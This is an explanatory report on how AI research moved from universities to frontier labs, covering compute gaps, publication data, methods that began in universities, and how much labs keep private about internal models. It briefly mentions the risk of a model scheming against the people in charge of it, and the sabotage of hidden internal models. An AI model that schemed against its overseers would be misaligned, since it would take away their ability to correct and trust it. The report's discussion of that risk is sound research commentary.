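# What AI companies have and know that university researchers do not

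## How AI research moved from universities to companies

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to get machines to do things that take intelligence in people, such as understanding language, recognising images or planning. Universities did much of the research for decades, but since about 2012 the centre of the field has moved to companies. A few of these companies, known as frontier labs, now train the most capable AI models; they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. University research groups rely mainly on grants and university funds, and none has nearly as much computing power, data or staff as a frontier lab. Frontier labs also keep much of what they learn private.

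### What it takes to make a language model

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, the model reads some text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model's remaining prediction error on unseen text is called the pretraining loss. A pretrained model has learned a lot, but it mostly continues whatever text it is given. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a maths problem or writing software. A person, another model or an automatic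 check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to high scores more likely.

Researchers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Records*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, gives the example of Meta's Llama 2-70B, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The training run used about 1,000 chips for 72 days, and Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and energy cost $1.1 million. Leading models have since trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI).

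Pretraining uses text as data, and reinforcement learning uses tasks and a way to score them. Training also requires skilled people, because nobody can calculate beforehand which data mixture, order of steps and settings will work best. Researchers find out by running many smaller trials before the big run. The operations used in those trials are the experiment compute, which the $1.1 million figure for Llama 2 leaves out. The trials produce the recipe, which is the data mixture, training steps and settings that someone would need to reproduce the model.

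### The shift since 2012

Nearly every major US corporation had an AI group in the 1980s, according to Sam Work's *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a dissertation based on 12 interviews with researchers. Those groups worked on expert systems, programs that apply logical rules to a store of facts. Faith in expert systems faded, and in the 1990s the label "AI" was bad for business. Companies invested again with machine learning, in which programs improve from data. In 2014, Google bought the research company DeepMind for somewhere between $400 million and $600 million.

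Companies had moved into AI research before and then pulled back, but this time was different because of hardware. In 2012 AlexNet, a University of Toronto system, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It used deep learning, which stacks many layers of simple computing units, and ran on graphics chips designed for video games. According to *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), most researchers before 2012 used the same general-purpose machines and competed on ideas, while afterwards a group could win by having better hardware. The compute in use had been doubling about every two years, but after 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months.

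Ahmed and Wahed then tried to measure who gained, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated the 2012 result as a natural experiment because few people had expected it. They used conferences in other areas, such as software engineering, to estimate how AI conferences would have developed without deep learning. Compared with that estimate, the large technology firms on Fortune's global list published 44 more papers a year per AI conference, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301st to 500th published 5 fewer.

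The less wealthy universities lost ground first, while the elite ones did well, partly by writing papers with companies. Ahmed and Wahed attributed part of this gap to unequal access to compute, which they called the "compute divide". The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. They inferred the role of compute from the vocabulary of the papers, which showed that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did. But large firms also had more data and could pay researchers more, and word counts can't really separate those advantages from compute.

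Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson published the best-known figures on the shift in a 2023 *Science* article, which is introduced in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the ten largest models, measured by number of parameters and averaged over three years, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. On 20 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, a company, alone or with a university, held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 onward.

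The 38% is out of date by now, and industry's share of papers has since gone down. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with an industry author was higher at the end than at the start, but it had dropped noticeably from a peak between 2018 and 2021. Two other studies, using different methods, found a similar bend:

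- Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two conferences. The share that companies and universities wrote together was flat until 2017, climbed until 2020 or 2021, and then fell.
- Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at whom authors thanked for money. Papers acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and slipped to 9% in 2022.

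The number of industry papers at the five conferences may not have fallen, even though industry's share has. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the number fell, but they plot only the share, and the conferences doubled in size between 2020 and 2024, from 5,921 papers to 12,026. Industry's share would have had to drop by more than about half for the number of its papers to fall. Gnewuch and Ruas think the large companies may be moving to their own publishing channels, which is plausible, though acknowledgements can't show it. The most-cited work gives a better hint. Stanford HAI counted 19 industry papers among the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 and six among those of 2024, but warns that such lists shift as citations accumulate.

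Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and industry produced 11.5%, by Stanford HAI's count. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied AI preprints, which are papers posted online before review. They collected 12,520 for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025, and universities supplied the largest share throughout. Joint papers by university and company authors were rarer than they would be if authors teamed up without regard to employer.

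Companies, by contrast, now lead in producing models. Universities produced the most notable models each year until 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). In 2023, companies produced 51 and universities 15. The AI Index lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. The obvious reason is cost. According to Stanford HAI, Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 on its first transformer, the design behind today's language models, and almost $200 million on computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023.

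The transformer also shows that companies do basic science themselves, rather than only applying what universities discover. Google researchers invented it, and it went into products almost at once. The 2023 *Science* article argues that the AI models companies use are often the ones that advance basic research, so whoever dominates the applied work also influences the basic work.

### What the counts leave out

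"Notable" has a definition, and the definition does some of the work. The AI Index takes its list from Epoch AI, whose criteria are in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these:

- it has more than 5,000 citations;
- its training cost more than $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher;
- more than a million people use it each month;
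- it was the best in existence at some task of real interest;
- it has comparable historical significance, or Epoch AI's staff judge it as notable as the rest.

The tests for cost and users almost inevitably favour companies. Once somebody has spent $200 million on a model, a newcomer must spend $2 million to qualify on cost alone. The citation test could favour universities, but 5,000 citations take years to gather. The list also counts only trained models, so it leaves out a lot of what universities do, and can leave out even research that changes how everyone trains models. Epoch AI gives the example of an excluded paper that used small models playing board games to study scaling laws, the regularities in how performance grows with compute.

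The counts also change after publication. Epoch AI adds the most prominent models within days and less prominent ones up to months later. Stanford HAI's 2024 figures for 2023 add up to 68 models, without mentioning joint ones, while a chart in the 2026 AI Index shows 119 for the same year. Figures for the 2026 edition also differ slightly. The full chapter lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter lists 59 and 35. The broad finding still holds, because a gap of 87 to 1 is large enough to absorb many late additions, but small differences between years mean little.

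Studies also define "industry" differently. Coakley and colleagues count a paper as industry if it has at least one company author. Epoch AI calls a model a collaboration only when at least 30% of the authors come from each side. A paper by nine professors and one Google engineer would therefore be industry in the first count and academia in the second. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, examined the papers accepted at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and noted that many leading authors now hold both a university post and a position at a major AI lab.

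For this report, the most important omission from Epoch AI's database is internal models, which companies use themselves but have not released. The database includes only models whose existence is reliably documented, so internal models are usually missing, as is everything the companies learned while making them.

### Being able to do and being able to know

The counts above are about what university groups can do. Whether a group can train a model of a given size depends on its chips, money and staff. Stanford HAI said in 2024 that no university in the world could build a system on a par with industry's.

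Lack of knowledge and lack of hardware are separate problems for university groups. A group may understand how a company trained a model but lack the chips to repeat the training. Or it may have enough chips to use a new technique that needs little compute, but never have heard of it. A grant for more hardware solves the first problem. It helps with the second only if the group can rediscover the technique on its own, which is easier with more compute for experiments but also takes luck and a reason to look.

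"What a company knows in private" covers at least four different things, and an imaginary frontier lab will do to illustrate them.

An AI company may know that a result exists when university researchers do not. Suppose its lab discovers that a model can keep improving for months by setting its own exercises, an idea most researchers had given up on, and keeps the discovery secret. Outsiders don't know there is a method to find, so a sensible doctoral student picks another subject. The lab could change that with one sentence saying that the method works, without giving any details.

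A lab can keep secret how capable its best model is. For example, its public model might handle programming jobs that take a skilled engineer a day, while an internal model handles jobs that take two weeks. Academics who test the public model would measure it correctly but underestimate what AI can do. The lab could end this secrecy by releasing the internal model or publishing honest test results, without explaining how it built the model.

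Suppose an AI company releases a new model. Anyone can try it, so university researchers soon learn what it can do. But nobody outside the company can see that much of the model's improvement came from doubling the share of computer code in the last tenth of pretraining.

A company lab knows which of its own ideas failed. Suppose it spent three months and forty large runs on a new kind of memory that worked well in small models but stopped helping in big ones. It drops the idea and publishes nothing. The next year, a university group gets the same good results in small models, publishes them, and uses its whole compute budget to take the idea further. Universities also leave failures unpublished, but another university could afford to repeat most of those experiments, whereas it could not afford forty large runs.

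## Whether universities can still contribute: two views

AI researchers disagree about how much it matters that universities can't run large-scale experiments. Pessimists think that universities can no longer do the most important research, because it takes computing power they can't afford. Optimists think that good ideas still come from cheap experiments, and that companies then scale up the ideas that work.

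### The pessimistic view

Mengdi Wang of Princeton University took the pessimistic view in 2026, saying that research has become impossible without compute. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) collected the evidence for a milder view in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They argue that universities will play a smaller part in research that needs a lot of compute, and that influential models will get less independent scrutiny as a result.

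The study used a database of about 650 notable models and sorted them by who made them. It excluded models that qualified as notable only because they were widely used, a criterion that favours companies, and kept those that set a record, had historical importance or were among the most-cited tenth of their period. It counted a model as large if it used more training compute than three quarters of the models of its time.

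Academic labs made around 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams of only company researchers made around 81%. Of 23 language and image models with over a billion parameters released that year, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest comparable model from an academically led team, ProtT5-XXL, was trained on protein sequences using supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its training took less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model.

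Papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference showed a similar gap. Teams with a company member reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, and around 30% of them had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team. This is partly because companies have more money, and partly because large groups of chips need engineers to keep them running, while a doctoral student often works alone or in a small team. But Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap is a matter of choice, since academic research is more varied and much of it needs little compute.

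All this shows that universities have mostly stopped making large models. "Large" here only means expensive for its time, so the evidence doesn't show that the important discoveries come from these models.

Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at which topics universities work on. They searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications in the 25 biggest subfields of machine learning for words that suggest heavy computing, such as "billion", "large-scale" and "GPU" (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip used to train most AI models). Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of a topic's papers that came from academic-only teams. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%.

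The word list is crude, since it also includes "size", "memory" and "days", though the result held up when the list was changed. A more serious problem is that the cause could run the other way. Companies may have moved into language research because it was profitable, and used their GPUs for it, which would produce the same correlation even if nobody had been shut out. The words also became 17.8% more common in academic abstracts, compared with 33.0% in industry ones.

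In computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, companies and universities seem to have worked on much the same topics. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) analysed 14,686 papers from five conferences between 2010 and 2019. The share with a company author rose from under 20% to over 40%. Software sorted the papers into 20 topics by their vocabulary, and the mix of topics was similar for companies and universities. This is weak evidence against the idea that companies crowd universities out, because the data end before the largest models appeared and a topic like "object tracking" can include both cheap and very expensive experiments.

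Besiroglu and colleagues' final argument is about scrutiny. Companies do test their own models, and often have good commercial reasons to. But customers and regulators understand the risks of AI poorly, so the market rewards safety only weakly, and a company that spends longer on testing may lose the advantage of being first. University researchers have more freedom to criticise. Emily Bender and colleagues published a well-known critique of large language models in 2021, and Google reportedly dismissed one of its employees over her part in it.

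Outsiders also need something to examine, and companies share less than universities do. Besiroglu and colleagues found 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, 69 of which came with public code. They estimated that an all-university team had about an 81% chance of publishing its code and an all-company team about 49%. The estimate is rough because there were so few papers, and the true difference could be much smaller.

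Besiroglu and colleagues did not measure scrutiny itself, for example by counting the flaws that outsiders found in different models. One of their own findings suggests that outsiders will examine a company's model if they can get it. Google released BERT, a language model that anyone could download, in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Besiroglu and colleagues also recommend more public computing for academics, independent audits, and programmes that let researchers test closed models under controlled conditions. These proposals suggest that access matters at least as much as hardware.

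Some pessimists worry less about science than about whom the research serves. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that universities often put the public interest ahead of profit. For instance, a company might prefer AI that replaces workers to AI that helps them if replacement sells better. Academics who lack both access to company models and the means to build their own can't easily work out why a model gives biased results, or offer an alternative. Brookings also doubts that universities can keep to basic science, since basic and applied work overlap in AI, as they did with the transformer.

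Brookings gives a good example of research in the public interest, but the example counts against the pessimists' view. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, found racial and gender bias in commercial facial-recognition systems. They needed access to the finished products and a well-chosen set of photographs, but they didn't have to train a rival system.

Such work requires people who know the technology and don't work for the companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that AI labs are drawing professors and students out of universities, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

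### The optimistic view

Machine learning researchers Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Yi Ma argued in 2026 that important work doesn't need the clusters of many thousands of linked chips that frontier labs use. For example, the experiments for a prize-winning paper by Pasquale Minervini of the University of Edinburgh ran overnight on one GPU. But John Thickstun of Cornell University conceded that the minimum cost of basic research has risen.

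Minervini's paper and Thickstun's concession are compatible. One cheap success refutes the claim that research without a cluster is impossible, but we can infer little from it about how often such successes happen, or whether they are getting rarer as the minimum cost rises.

Tim Dettmers, who runs a university lab, is more optimistic than most of those who think universities can still contribute. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Dettmers (2026) expects limited resources to lead university labs to the most exciting work of the next decade. Many of the students he hears from are pessimistic. When he asked a class of 150 who was afraid of not finding a job, about 80% raised their hands. He also disagrees with doctoral students who write to him that academic research is meaningless and that they can't wait to leave for a frontier lab.

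His main evidence is software for running big models on small computers. A model normally stores each parameter in 16 bits. Dettmers and his students reduced this to 1.5 bits for a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That shrinks the model from about 70 gigabytes to under 7, and it produces 450 tokens a second on a Mac. They also describe running a DeepSeek model with 550 billion parameters on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. The model would need about 1,100 gigabytes at 16 bits.

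In another test, the lab told an AI agent (a model that carries out a long task by itself) to find a new problem in bioinformatics and work on it. Within about two hours, the agent found faults in the data that researchers use to compare methods for that problem, but it did not beat the best existing method.

Scarcity may not give universities an advantage here. A company that serves a model to millions of people pays for every token, so it also has a strong reason to make models cheaper to run. Dettmers's examples also start from Qwen and DeepSeek, models that companies had already trained and decided to give away. They show how much a small lab can do with a finished model, but not whether it could have discovered how to make one.

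### Four methods that began in universities

If the optimists are right, today's large models should be built with methods that university researchers developed on modest hardware. Four well-known candidates are attention, diffusion, FlashAttention and direct preference optimization.

Attention lets a model look back at the parts of its input that matter most for its next step. Before 2014, neural translation programs usually squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. This worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list of numbers for each source word instead. Before writing each new word, their program scores how relevant every source word is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted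 average:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here h₁ is the list of numbers for the first source word, α₁ is its weight, and c is the summary that helps the program choose the next word. The program learns to score relevance during training, along with everything else. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 26.75 on English-to-French, compared with 17.82 for a similar program without attention.

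Bahdanau worked at Jacobs University Bremen, and Cho and Bengio at the Université de Montréal. Their funding came mostly from Canadian public sources. Their longest training run took 252 hours. They named the type of GPU they used, a workstation card, but did not say how many.

Google then scaled attention up. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed the part of the network that read words one after another and relied on attention instead, so that GPUs could process all the words of a training sentence at once. Training the paper's larger model took 3.5 days on eight GPUs and about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Six years later, training Meta's Llama 2-70B took roughly 37,000 times as much compute.

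A well-equipped university group could have done that 3.5-day run. The experiments that led up to it would have been harder to match, since one of the inventors alone tested what the paper calls "countless model variants". Such a search can take far more computing than training the final model. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) gives figures for a later Google project that searched automatically for a better transformer. On eight GPUs of the same type, that search would have taken 274,120 hours, or about 31 years, compared with 84 hours to train the original transformer.

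Diffusion, the method behind many image generators, also came from universities. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, at Stanford and Berkeley, took the idea from physics in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They gradually added random noise to the training data until no structure remained, and trained a network to reverse the process one small step at a time. The trained network can then turn pure noise into something new, such as a picture.

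Jonathan Ho and colleagues at Berkeley got high-quality pictures from this method in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), partly by simplifying the training so that the network only has to predict the noise in a picture. US federal grants supported the work, but Google provided the chips through a research programme.

OpenAI researchers followed with *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), which found that results improved smoothly with larger models and more training compute. That gave anyone with a large budget a good reason to spend it on diffusion. Companies soon did, although industry and university work are hard to separate here. Besiroglu and colleagues list the image generator Stable Diffusion as an industry model, but much of its design came from researchers at LMU Munich, and the company Stability AI supplied the compute.

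*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) makes attention faster without changing its results. In a transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so 10,000 tokens need 100 million scores. Moving these scores in and out of a GPU's main memory takes longer than calculating them. FlashAttention splits the calculation into blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip and keeps running totals, so the GPU never has to store the full table of scores.

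Researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo developed FlashAttention, and their main training tests used eight GPUs. With it, they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, up to three times as fast as a common implementation. PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build models, added FlashAttention in 2023. Researchers from the chipmaker Nvidia and from Meta helped write the third version of FlashAttention in 2024.

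Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The usual method first trains a separate model to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of them, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the main model towards high scores without letting it stray too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, realised that the ideal result of this procedure obeys a simple equation:

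score = β × log(p / p₀) + k

Here p is the probability the trained model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β controls how closely the trained model must stay to the starting one. The term k is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when you compare two answers. You can therefore train the model directly on people's choices, by raising p / p₀ for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a scoring model or reinforcement learning.

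The Stanford group tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Meta used it the next year on Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion. DPO was mostly a mathematical insight, the kind of contribution optimists have in mind. But the group relied on models that others had trained, and two of its three main experiments used human choices that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected and published.

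The early work on all four methods was cheap by industry standards, and companies then used the methods at much larger scale. This is good evidence that a university group can change how companies build models, but poor evidence of how often that happens, because these are four famous successes and nobody has a comparable list of university ideas that had no such effect. The methods also date from 2014 to 2023, so they can't show whether universities still contribute as much in 2026.

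More recent examples are hard to find partly because companies keep their training methods secret. Outsiders know that Llama 3 used DPO because Meta published a long report about the model. Brookings notes that OpenAI and Google kept secret how they trained ChatGPT and Bard. A frontier lab today may be using DPO, a descendant of it, or a private invention that made it obsolete. The public record might look much the same whether university methods had become less important since 2023 or companies were still using them but had stopped saying so.

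### Where the two views really part

Both sides mostly agree that universities can't train frontier models and that some cheap research is useful. They disagree more about whether findings from small models hold for large ones. If they usually do, a university group can test an idea on a few GPUs and leave the expensive work of scaling it up to a company. Attention and diffusion were both tested at universities before companies scaled them up.

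It's hard to tell in advance whether an idea will work at a larger scale. Bahdanau and colleagues, who invented attention, worried that it might not suit other tasks because their program had to calculate a weight for every pair of source and translated words. With 40 words on each side that is only 1,600 weights, but with 100,000 it would be 10 billion. Attention became the basis of large language models anyway, helped by later work such as FlashAttention. Its inventors were too cautious, but a researcher with promising results from a small model can just as easily be too hopeful, and someone has to pay for a large run to find out.

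The other disagreement is about whether studying a finished model can replace training one. A university group can download a model and look for biases, compress it, examine its inner workings or train it further with DPO. This is enough for many questions about how models behave, as long as companies keep releasing good models.

But a finished model is the result of a single training run. Suppose a group wants to know whether extra computer code in the pretraining data made a model better at logic. The clean test is to train the model twice, with and without the extra code, and keep everything else the same. Almost no university can afford this for a very large model. Universities can do it with a small one, but then they have to hope that the answer also holds at large scale.

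## How much a company knows in private: two views

A university group doesn't have to repeat a company's large training runs if the company shares the results. Outsiders disagree about how much companies keep private. Some think an insider at a frontier lab is only a few months ahead of a well-informed outsider. Others think a leading company could keep its best models to itself, use them for its own research, and get far ahead without anyone outside noticing.

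### A few months ahead

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates how far ahead insiders are. He compares taking a job at a frontier lab, where he would see what an employee normally sees, with having a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know n months from now, including rumours. He guesses that the two would be equally useful for learning about AI if the ball looked 2.5 months ahead.

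Shlegeris also asked some people who work at AI companies, and their median answer was similar. That is mildly reassuring, since they have information he lacks. But he doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey.

He counts only information that would help him make AI go well, and he thinks the most important information is about safety practice. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave well, what goes wrong and how the company prevents misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He wants to know how companies combine it with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, because the details could affect the risk that a model schemes against the people in charge of it.

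Insiders disagree about how much this knowledge matters. Some told Shlegeris that it had moderately changed their views on the risk, while others said it had not changed theirs much. One commenter on the post thought character training was already fairly open, since OpenAI and Anthropic both write about how they want their models to behave.

Shlegeris puts knowledge of what models can do in second place. Employees use a model before the company announces it, and OpenAI had both GPT-4 and its first reasoning model, o1, for months before the public did. He thinks such leads have become rarer because companies now compete too hard to hold back a good model. When he wrote, in May 2026, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, but it had published test results one month after starting to use the model internally. Employees can also misjudge their own work. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised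 the people who built it.

Shlegeris ranks algorithms last. His main evidence is open-weight models, which Epoch AI found to be four months behind the best closed models on average in 2026. The companies that make them have less compute and worse data than the frontier labs, so if the frontier labs also had powerful secret methods, you would expect a bigger gap. He adds that many secrets about algorithms wouldn't matter for safety. He thinks no publicly known change in model architecture since OpenAI's first GPT model is important for understanding alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

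Rivals also learn some of what a company keeps private. Shlegeris often hears gossip about one company from friends at another, and he knows of little that all the frontier labs knew but the public did not.

Some statistical evidence suggests that secret methods matter less than compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, its release period and the company that made it. If a company's models regularly score higher than their compute and release date predict, the company probably has effective secret methods.

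They did find that companies' private methods mattered, mainly in smaller models, where some companies got the same performance with up to 61 times less compute than others. But among the best models, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and improvements in method shared across the field had the same effect as a further 7.5-fold increase.

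This is decent evidence about 2022 to early 2025, though it could miss a new secret. Mertens and colleagues measured each company's average advantage over the whole period, so the effect of a method that one lab invented in late 2024 would mostly fall in the 32–47% of the variation they couldn't explain. They also counted only the compute used in the training run itself, not the compute a lab used on trials to find a better recipe, although much of its private knowledge comes from those trials.

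### Who is 2.5 months behind

The 2.5-month figure compares the value of a company's private information with the value of seeing into the future. It is different from the disclosure lag, which is the time before outsiders learn what a company has learned. Suppose an employee knows one valuable training method that will stay secret for three years, and otherwise knows only what everyone knows. She might still prefer a look three months ahead to knowing the method, because it would show her a bit of everything, including new models, papers and laws. So the estimate can be small even if some secrets last for years.

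The value of private information also depends on what it is for. A university group that wants to improve training methods would care most about algorithms, which Shlegeris ranks last, and about which ideas had already failed in large runs. He wasn't estimating the value of either to such a group.

Shlegeris is also unusually well connected. He talks to researchers at frontier labs all the time, and some of them occasionally let slip what sound like important secrets. A typical professor hears much less, and so would need a crystal ball that looks further ahead to match the job, for two reasons. The job would teach the professor more, because more of what employees know would be new. Each month of the crystal ball would also tell the professor less, because it would show only what the professor was going to find out, without the gossip. The professor might need to see six months or a year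 ahead, but nobody has tried to estimate this.

Employees don't know everything, either. Shlegeris thinks that taking a technical job at a company would close more than half of the gap between what an outsider like him knows and what the chief executive knows. *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, a post on the EA Forum, where many people interested in AI safety write, expects companies to reserve key information for senior researchers and to tighten access as the stakes rise. Employees of one company also have to wait for news about the others. If three companies each had a different important secret, a new employee at one of them would go from knowing none of the secrets to knowing at most one.

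A crystal ball would not give outsiders everything that insiders gain. Readers of the post pointed out that people learn more from running their own experiments than from reading about someone else's, and that people inside a lab may work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. But one reader noted that working at a lab can also make people less informed, because employees who are sure their company has the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

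### Academics who study old models

Company secrets are only one reason academics fall behind. Much of the academic literature also lags well behind the models that anyone can use.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that test language models in areas such as medicine, law and education. They compared the models in each paper with the best one the public could use at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its much later Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

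The 10.45-point figure may be too high, because most papers didn't give the date of their tests and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, so the typical gap could be between the two figures.

Medical research shows the same trend. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) calculated how old the newest model family in each study was when the study came out. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in the spring of 2026. Researchers were switching to newer models, but too slowly to stop the average from rising. If they had kept to the same mix of model families as in 2023, it would have reached almost 33 months.

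Slow journals only partly explain why published evaluations cover outdated models. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Some were journal articles that came out after the developer had released a newer model. In 80.6% of those with usable records, the newer model was already out when the journal received the manuscript. The models studied in preprints were about 109 days younger than those in journal submissions.

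Many of these papers are by doctors, lawyers and teachers rather than machine learning researchers, and someone who publishes on an old model may well use the newest one every day. So the figures show how out of date published studies are, not how much a typical AI professor knows. A reader who relies on those studies could be a year or more behind on what public models can do, but would have easier ways to catch up than learning a company's secrets.

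### Far ahead and out of sight

Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney argued for a much larger private lead in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). They start from the fact that companies spend months testing and refining every major model before releasing it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and was not due for release for months.

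Acharya and Delaney's main argument is about incentives. Once a model can do the work of software engineers and AI researchers, a company may gain more by using it than by selling it, because a customer could use the same model to catch up. A company that keeps such a model to itself can build a better one sooner, and then has even more reason to keep that one private. Their example is Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and offers only to its own engineers.

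Acharya and Delaney had thin evidence in 2025, and neither of their examples shows a long lead that outsiders could not see. OpenAI had announced its mathematics model, so outsiders knew that it existed and roughly how good it was. And a company might keep a coding assistant to itself simply because it contains a lot of information about the company's private code. Acharya and Delaney do show why a company might want a hidden lead and why it would be bad for security. They worry that spies could steal a hidden model, or that someone could sabotage it and so corrupt the models it helps to build. They want the US government to require companies to disclose more about their most capable internal systems.

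Shlegeris largely agrees about the future. He expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the short term, as competition pushed companies to release faster. But he thinks it could grow a lot if one company's AI systems speed up its research enough to put it solidly ahead. It would then no longer need to release its best model to keep its customers. It might also sell finished applications that hide how the underlying model works, and less gossip might reach outsiders. So his 2.5-month figure applies to May 2026, and he doesn't expect it to hold in the period when he thinks information will matter most.

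A lead of the same number of months can also mean more progress when research is faster. If research went four times as fast, 2.5 months would bring as much progress as ten months do now. An outsider who was 2.5 months behind might then spend a whole project on a question that a company had already answered.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, thinks the lead will also grow when measured in months. Releasing a model takes effort away from building the next one, because the company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model for things customers want and AI research doesn't need, such as making slides. If new models start to replace whole groups of workers, each release might also provoke the public and the government. According to Patel,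 a company will expect to earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of its current models.

This forecast is based on incentives, but some incentives favor releasing models. A company that stops releasing good models may lose the sales and investors that pay for its expensive chips. Patel's reasoning applies best when one company is far enough ahead to take that risk, which is also the condition in Shlegeris's forecast.

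Patel proposes a rule that no company may use a model to help build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to make a model safe before releasing it, but they would have to wait before using it to get further ahead.

Newer evidence suggests that the gap is already substantial. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed an internal model, Model 2, that was better than Claude Mythos 5. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article's more than two dozen sources described a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use only.

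These reports weaken Shlegeris's argument that competition forces early release. The companies still compete, but Mills's sources say the companies have struggled to make the new models safe enough for the public. In May, Shlegeris gave little weight to that reason for delay. His estimate applied to a time when companies usually released a model soon after testing it. By November, some employees doubted that their companies could release their best models at all.

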